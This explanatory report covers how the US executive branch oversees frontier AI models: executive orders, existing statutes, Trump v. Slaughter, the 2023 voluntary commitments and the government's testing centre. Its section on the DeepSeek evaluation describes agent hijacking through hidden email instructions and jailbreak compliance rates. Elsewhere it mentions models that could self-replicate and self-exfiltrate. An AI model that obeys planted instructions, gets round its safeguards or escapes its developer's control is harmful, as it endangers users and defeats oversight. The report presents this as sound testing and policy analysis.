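# A new AI regulator or voluntary partnership: how the US executive branch oversees frontier models

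## What the executive branch can do with and without Congress

The United States has no federal agency responsible for regulating the most capable artificial intelligence models. Since 2023, the executive branch (the President and the departments and agencies under the President) has overseen these models mostly through agreements with the companies that build them, and occasionally through legal powers that Congress created for other purposes. *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer on that summer's events, describes oversight as running through "existing legal authorities and informal coordination" instead of legislation written for AI.

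Policymakers disagree about whether this is enough. One option is a statutory regulator, an agency that Congress creates by law. It could require a developer (a company that trains and releases frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google) to hand over information, meet conditions before a release and pay fines for breaking the rules. The other option is a voluntary partnership, which a developer may decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research staff, presents legislators with a choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring certain models to be tested before release.

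A voluntary partnership needs no vote in Congress, and officials can change its terms as the technology changes. But the Congressional Research Service points out that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers stay away, the criteria for inclusion are too narrow, or the time for testing is too short. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accept that even voluntary review has drawbacks. A company that takes part releases its models later than one that does not, and officials who help choose which organisations get early access can favour some firms over others. They think voluntary review is still worthwhile because the alternative is government access through back channels without stable rules, and they expect lasting rules to come only from Congress.

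### Frontier models and access before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes such models as able to perform a wide variety of tasks and to match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced systems. A model can lose this status when better ones appear.

Governments want to examine these models early mainly because they can be used to attack computer systems. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) cites the models' ability to find previously unknown software flaws, write working code to exploit them, and run complex cyber operations with little human help. Developers learn of these abilities weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse, according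 to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it, would give those institutions some of that time. A hospital or water utility, for example, could patch its software before attackers had access to the model.

This kind of access can have very different legal bases. They differ in who decides, what the developer must do, what happens if it refuses, and who can review the decision. For a new medicine, the Food and Drug Administration decides. The manufacturer must submit evidence from trials, may not sell the drug without approval, and can challenge a denial in court.

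The executive branch's powers over frontier models are less settled. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and outsiders cannot inspect the threshold because it is classified.

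### What an order can do and what needs a statute

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. It cannot by itself create new legal duties for private companies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power Congress has delegated. Orders that rest on the Constitution alone tend to concern the military or foreign relations. Domestic orders usually need authority from a statute.

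Within those bounds, a President can use an executive order to set priorities and deadlines for agencies, assign work among them, direct the spending of money that Congress has already appropriated and put existing statutory powers to use. Most of Executive Order 14409 consists of such instructions. It directs agencies to strengthen the defences of government networks, hire cybersecurity specialists and set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The order does not supply new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funding for it in the 2027 budget.

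The leading case on the outer limit of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court struck down the order because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Richards sets out the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have adopted. A President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has been silent, the President acts in a "zone of twilight" and must rely on independent constitutional powers. When the action conflicts with the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb".

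An order that required a licence for every new frontier model would probably start in the twilight zone, because Congress has neither granted nor expressly refused such a power. The President would then need a constitutional power of his own to support the order, but the power to regulate commerce belongs to Congress. National security would be the likeliest argument, but Truman also made that argument and lost. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024), a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI written before the current administration took office, reached a similar view. It concluded that new legislation would almost certainly be needed for a robust system to track and license the models, for fines for breaking new safety rules, and for an agency with power to enforce those rules. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 rules out any reading that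 would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the order does not test whether the President could require them without Congress.

Orders are also easy to undo. A new President can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, as President Trump did on January 20, 2025, when he rescinded President Biden's main AI order of October 2023. To repeal a statute, both houses of Congress must pass a bill, and the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A developer planning several years ahead can therefore rely more on a statutory duty than on an order.

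### Powers already in law

A President who wants to pressure an AI developer without waiting for Congress has three main tools: export controls, the Defense Production Act and the government's power as a buyer. Congress designed none of them to judge whether an AI model is safe.

**Export controls** let the Commerce Department require a licence before technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies them through detailed regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Some rules cover particular products, while "catch-all" rules depend on how the buyer will use the technology. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) note that for more than 30 years the catch-all rules have prohibited anyone from exporting American software or technology that they know would support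 work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The researchers think these rules already cover the use of American language models for that purpose.

The controls need a foreign element, so they give the department no general authority over what an American company offers to Americans at home. But when people use a service over the internet, it can be hard to restrict foreign access without restricting everyone's. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a private letter from the bureau restricting foreign access led Anthropic to take its newest model offline within days of release.

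The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the President require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of other orders and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act defines "national defense" broadly. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a definition that includes homeland security, energy production and space as well as military programmes. But Richards points to one of the limits in the Act's text. The President may not use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met in another way. A frontier model that a company can offer to millions of customers at once does not look scarce in that sense.

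CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes the Defense Production Act as a collection of separate authorities, some narrow and some potentially broad, though public debate often treats it as a licence to take over companies. What the government can do under the Act therefore depends largely on which authority it invokes. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act to require companies building especially large models to disclose details of their training and safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). Requiring companies to report test results is a much more limited use of power than banning a model's release, so the order is weak support for using the Act to impose a ban. Congress also keeps some control, because most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

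**Federal purchasing** gives the executive branch influence only over developers that want the government's business. A department can write conditions into its contracts and decline to buy a model that government testers have not examined. Procurement statutes provide the legal basis, including one that lets the President set policies for economical and efficient buying. Bullock counts conditions on federal funding among the more promising tools for AI oversight, and the Center for American Progress lists contracts and grants among the powers the White House could apply to AI. But a condition with little connection to what the government is buying is likely to be challenged in court. Grants are even harder to use for influence because Congress decides what they are for. Richards discusses a 2017 order to withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officials. A federal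 appeals court ruled that the executive branch could not do so without authority from Congress.

Lawyers disagree about how much further existing law stretches. Bullock also ranks the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as promising. It lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions that involve foreign interests. The analysis in Lawfare covered a narrower question, whether a President could force developers to submit models for vetting. It dismissed both the emergency powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 fairly quickly, which left the Defense Production Act as the remaining candidate. The two views are compatible, because a power to cut off a foreign customer does not necessarily include a power to order a test in California.

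### Checks on a regulator and on an informal agreement

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally sets the steps a federal regulator must follow to make a rule. The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and then publishes the final rule with its reasons and its answers to the main objections. A party harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its statute, skipped a required step or failed to give a reasoned explanation. Congress oversees the agency separately. Its committees question officials, the Senate confirms agency heads, and both houses control the budget and can rewrite the law.

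The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow direct review of the President's own actions, but Richards notes that people can still sue the agencies that carry out an order. Export controls are a larger exception, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export statute from the Act, including its provisions on public comment and court review. A developer can therefore face a binding export restriction with few of the usual ways to contest it, although it can still bring constitutional claims.

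Most of the checks do not apply to an informal agreement because there is no rule to review. Officials do not have to publish a draft, hear from the public or give reasons. The developer has consented, so it has little to challenge in court, and it may not want to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs. A rival company or a hospital that was refused early access would struggle to show that the government had broken any legal duty to it. Under section 5(c), Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

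Congressional committees can still oversee an arrangement, voluntary or not, by summoning officials, demanding documents and attaching conditions to funding. But they need to know what to ask about, and the administration reportedly completed the order's voluntary framework in early August 2026 and declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and agency independence

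For most of a century, Congress could also protect a regulator from political pressure by creating an independent agency, whose heads the President could remove only for cause. The Supreme Court took away most of that option on June 29 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of those failings and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935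 decision, had upheld the same protection for the same agency. The Supreme Court then agreed to decide whether the protection violated the separation of powers and, if so, whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

The Court answered yes to both questions, by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who cannot carry out the laws alone. The officers who help him are using his power, so he must be able to dismiss them, and voters can then hold him responsible for what they do. In 1935 the Court had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC as an agency with no executive power. Roberts rejected that description because the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court, all of which the Court classed as executive powers.

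A regulator of frontier models would need much the same powers to bind developers. For this reason, some commentators argue that any such agency would answer to the White House (e.g. Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

The Federal Reserve is the exception. *Slaughter* left its status open, but in a separate case the same day, the Court voted five to four to uphold its governors' protection from removal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of two national banks in the early republic, which operated with some independence from the President. It would be hard to find a precedent that old for an AI regulator.

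The decision concerns who can fire the members of commissions such as the FTC. It does not abolish the FTC or prevent Congress from creating new commissions. The Supreme Court also accepted that some bodies hold no executive power, and it cited earlier case law on investigating and gathering information in aid of Congress. On that reasoning, Congress could perhaps protect members of a commission that studied AI incidents and reported to legislators from being fired, but probably not members of one that could block a model's release. The Court did not settle how far its reasoning applies to certain specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, or to the lower ranks of the civil service.

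The justices disagreed about how this affects accountability. The majority reasoned that if a President can fire regulators, voters can hold the President responsible for them. Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, objected that the Court had unsettled more than a century of law and practice. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried that a business out of favour with the White House might now face several agencies acting together. Congress had given these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps assuming that no President would control them.

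The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways Congress can still slow a President down. Congress can keep the requirements that agencies take public comment and give reasons for their decisions. It can bar a commission from acting without a minimum number of members, which gives the Senate leverage when it withholds confirmation. It can also require a supermajority vote, so that a commission with seats for both parties could not act on the votes of the President's party alone. Each of these also slows the agency, and a regulator of frontier models might have only weeks to examine a new model before its planned release.

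## The 2023 company commitments and the Biden order

### Altman's request for a licensing agency

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee asked the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, how Congress should regulate AI. Altman said that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he proposed requiring licences and tests before developers could release their models. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he wanted a new American or global agency to license the most powerful systems.

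When senators pressed Altman on his worst fear, he mostly avoided specifics. But he later said the agency should block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", according to SecurityWeek. He meant models that could copy themselves and escape their developer's computers.

Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency. The law firm Pillsbury listed the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among them. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said companies should have to test their systems and disclose known risks before release. Under a licensing scheme like Altman's, the agency would have decided whether a model was safe enough to release, and a developer that refused to take part could not have lawfully released its model.

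Such an agency needed an act of Congress, and Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that legislators would write sweeping rules. Two years later, they still had not. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted fewer than 30 AI bills enacted since 2017. Nearly half were provisions in spending or defence legislation, and none gave an agency broad powers over how companies develop or use AI.

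### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. He said the companies had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching AI features. The 16 companies did very different work. For example, Nvidia mainly sold chips, and Scale AI mainly prepared training data for other companies.

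*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed the scope of the commitments between the first two rounds. The July text applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so it left out every model the public could already use. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This suited smaller companies, whose next model might be much better than their last and still fall short of GPT-4.

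The first commitment was to red-team all major public releases within scope, using both company staff and independent experts. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. Testers were to look for, among other things, help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, a model's ability to control physical systems or copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.

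Companies also agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which determine its outputs. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies would limit access to the weights to employees who needed it for their jobs, and would set up a programme to detect insider threats. For audio and images, they would develop watermarks or other marks of origin, along with tools to tell whether their own systems had produced a given piece of content.

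The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, public reports on each model's abilities and limitations, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that the commitments were not legally binding. The White House said that the companies would start immediately, but the text set no deadlines. Each company decided how much testing was enough. It promised to publish reports about its models but not about whether it was keeping its commitments, and nobody in government had the job of checking. A company that broke a commitment faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps have treated a false public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would have been hard to prove that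 a company had failed to "work toward" something.

The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so on paper the partnership was temporary. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the fact sheet for the July announcement, said the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

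### Whether the companies kept their promises

On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence that companies were sharing information, reporting publicly or rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws.

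Wang and colleagues carried out a fuller study, breaking the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the text. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers looked for evidence only in documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

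The researchers had to assign 480 scores, one for each of 16 companies on each of 30 indicators. Two of them scored each item independently and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average company satisfied 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, one indicator ahead of Anthropic, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average scores varied widely by commitment:

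| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The high score for watermarking is misleading, because half of the companies did not develop audio or image models and passed automatically. The score for model weight security is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 17%, because Palantir has a zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. On either figure, weight security was the weakest area, and at least ten companies scored zero. The discrepancy changes the overall average by less than one percentage point.

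The red-teaming results are more relevant to pre-release testing. Six companies scored zero, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of tests that covered every type of risk in the commitment text. They were also the only two to satisfy the indicator on sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's new testing centre. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they already had good commercial reasons to advertise.

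A low score means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and some had reasons not to. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Some of the zeros may also be due to commitments that did not suit the company, since several signatories did little or no model development.

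The scoring was generous in other respects, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Commitments with more indicators also count for more in the overall score. Public reporting has seven of the 30 indicators and rewards for reporting flaws have only two, so a company that publishes a lot about its models has an advantage.

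It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. If so, some of the high scores reflect work the companies would have done anyway.

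The researchers recommended that future commitments state precisely what counts as success, take account of each company's role in the industry, and require public progress reports, for example after six months. Anthropic had already set up a web page that matched its commitments to its actions. But without an agreed standard, companies can judge themselves too generously. Salesforce, for instance, cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

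### The duty to report large training runs

President Biden signed the promised order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023. It gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks, most of which imposed no direct duty on developers. The main exception was section 4.2, which used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on the training of their most powerful models.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. Because officials could not measure a model's abilities before it existed, the order used computing power as a provisional test. A company had to report if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a 1 followed by 26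 zeros (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

A company above the threshold had to give the government three kinds of information:

- its current and planned training activities, including how it protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them
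- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Until the government issued its own guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include in their reports any test results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of the model to influence events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and total power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach the reporting threshold for a model in about 12 days at full speed.

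On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Soon afterwards, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information", as Fox News reported. Wilfully refusing to answer such a survey is a crime under the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The voluntary commitments carried no such penalty, although the fine was trivial for companies of this size.

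The duty was still far weaker than the licence Altman had proposed. A developer had to tell the government about a dangerous test result, but it did not need permission to continue training or release the model. The government also had to keep the answers confidential, which protected trade secrets but meant the public could not tell whether a company had reported fully or what officials had done with the information.

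In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to replace the one-off survey with regular reports. Each quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It also acknowledged that the threshold for models was higher than the computing power behind "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would have applied mainly to the next generation of models.

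The bureau had to justify the rule on national defence grounds because the rule relied on the Defense Production Act. It argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would need these models, so the government had to know whether the models were available, reliable and secure against attack. It added that the government needed to prepare for hostile use of the models by foreign adversaries and others. This case was narrower than the one behind the order as a whole, which the Mercatus Center noted was also driven by concerns about discrimination and lost jobs.

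The public comment period on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024. The bureau had not issued a final rule when the administration changed just over three months later.

### The revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, through Executive Order 14148. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reporting duties lapsed with it, less than a year after the first survey. The new administration also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the Biden order.

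The Defense Production Act had not changed, and a later President could use it to send out a similar survey. The reporting duty was vulnerable because it depended on the order. A final rule would probably have lasted longer, because the department would have had to issue another rule to remove it. But the Biden administration took more than ten months to publish a proposed rule, which left little time to finalize it before the election.

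The reporting duty also ended just as models were starting to reach the size it was designed for, which limited what the government could learn. By May 2025, one analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service had identified only one model above the 10²⁶ threshold, xAI's Grok-3. The duty covered planned training as well as finished models, so the government may still have received some useful early warnings.

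The voluntary commitments outlasted the order. Revoking an instruction to federal agencies did not cancel the companies' promises, and the regulations meant to replace those promises were not yet in place. The commitments lasted longer than the reporting duty partly because they required so little. A new President had no rule to repeal, and a company could remain a signatory without showing that it had done anything.

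Altman's position had also shifted. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that American leadership in AI would require "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from his appearance two years earlier, when he had asked for an agency to license and audit AI models.

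## The Commerce Department's testing centre

### Three names since 2023

The AI Safety Institute, which has been renamed twice, is the federal government's main unit for testing frontier models. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic set those two companies apart in the scores on the 2023 commitments. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies.

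The department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Its remit covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The institute survived the revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025, although observers expected the new administration to shift its focus from AI safety to faster AI development.

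In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. The centre would still test models, but for fewer dangers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with foreign ones, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models, and argue against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

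The commercial side of this mission was still prominent in March 2026, when a presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of focus: the adoption of AI across the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Within weeks the administration was paying more attention to pre-release testing, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking abilities.

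*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order led to the unit's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was in use by October 12. This time only the vocabulary changed, and the mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

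### Money and staff

Congress allocates the centre $10 million a year. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. The fund exists to help federal agencies improve their technology, so the loan is not a lasting source of income.

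Britain's AI Security Institute, the closest foreign equivalent, has a much larger budget than the American centre and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American level. The estimates differ mainly because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

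The American centre has expertise. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, and Transformer reported that many people in Washington regard the centre's technical staff as among the government's best. But this small team has to test models from at least five American developers, assess Chinese models, and write guidance for the whole industry. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to a NIST figure reported in The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*.

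### How a voluntary test works

A test begins with an agreement between the centre and a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. These were memorandums of understanding, which set out how the parties intend to work together and normally cannot be enforced in court. Changing their terms required the companies' consent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

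The developer then gives the centre access to a model before public release. Testers can examine the model again after release, when the developer may have changed its safeguards or added tools. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* noted that developers may supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards. These versions are useful because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. Testers who saw only the refusal would learn little about what someone could do after stealing the model's weights or getting around its safeguards. Testers also need the version that the developer plans to release so they can learn how well its safeguards work.

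Next, the centre measures what the model can do. In cybersecurity, for example, testers can give a model software with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. They compare the result with those of earlier models, because a score alone does not show how much the danger has grown. The centre leads the unclassified evaluations and works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The TRAINS taskforce, a group of experts from across government, also takes part. The centre has not disclosed which benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) it will use.

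The centre can share its results with the developer and with other agencies. The public sees them only if the centre publishes a report or the developer mentions the test in its own documents. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. The AI centre's standards are voluntary, and most of its 40 or more evaluations have not led to a public report.

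If the centre finds a serious danger, it can warn the developer, suggest a fix and tell other parts of the government, but it cannot delay the release, order a repair or impose a fine. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre. The developer makes the final decision unless another agency has the power to intervene. Even when another agency does intervene, the centre may have little influence. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before export controls forced the company to take the model offline in June 2026, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

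A developer can also refuse to sign an agreement or stop cooperating, and no law penalises it. The strongest pressure to cooperate is commercial, because the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies may buy. A company that wants to sell to those agencies therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the centre.

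Companies have other reasons to take part. They can learn from government specialists in weapons and cyberattacks, whose expertise is hard to find elsewhere. They can also tell customers that someone outside the company has examined the model. In early June 2026, OpenAI publicly called for a stronger centre. A developer that already takes part may also want its competitors to go through the same tests.

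The first agreements led to a public report within months. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which they had carried out before its full release. The American team gave o1 a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges and compared it with several models already in use. It solved 45% of them, including three cryptography problems that none of the others had solved, while the best of the other models solved 35%. Outsiders could see from the report how far o1 had moved ahead in one dangerous area. The report did not recommend for or against release, and OpenAI did not need the institutes' approval.

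### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The centre's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, is a fuller example of its methods. DeepSeek makes its weights public, so the centre did not need the company's cooperation. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The tests used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others the centre had built with universities and federal agencies.

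Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. The largest gap was in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

The security tests looked at two ways to misuse a model. In the first, called agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read during a task. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might open a message with instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The centre simulated such attacks and counted how often agents obeyed the attacker. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, obeyed 12 times as often on average as agents running on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware.

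The second test concerned jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. When the centre used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims favouring the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

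The jailbreaking result is the easiest to interpret because it gives a rate for each side. The hijacking result is only a ratio, and a ratio of 12 could describe a common failure or a fairly rare one, so a business choosing a model would also need the underlying rates. Outsiders cannot fully repeat tests that rely on private benchmarks, although keeping the questions private stops developers from training their models on the answers.

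The centre's position is a further reason for caution, because its mission includes American dominance of international AI standards and it belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business. An evaluation that found Chinese models cheaper and safer would have been awkward to publish. The results could still be right, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to come from small design choices. But a reader could trust the comparison more if the centre published equally detailed reports on the weaknesses of American models.

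The centre evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It ranked models by their combined results on nine public benchmarks and a private test called PortBench. The public benchmarks covered cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, the natural sciences and abstract reasoning. PortBench requires a model to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

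The British institute also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, and it changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Like the American centre, it tests models in cooperation with developers and cannot block a release. But it has been more willing to publicise weaknesses in American models, such as a safeguard failure it found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The British institute's findings also appear more often than the American centre's in what the companies publish. Transformer compared the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's 2026 models Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This suggests, but does not prove, that the American testers found nothing. Developers choose what to include in these documents, and American findings may have been too sensitive to publish.

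Publishing its findings gives the British institute influence that does not depend on legal powers. A developer that knows a failure may become public has a reason to fix it first, and its customers can ask whether it has. But a developer that disagrees with a finding can still release the model, and companies may be less willing to share their next model if the institute embarrasses them too often.

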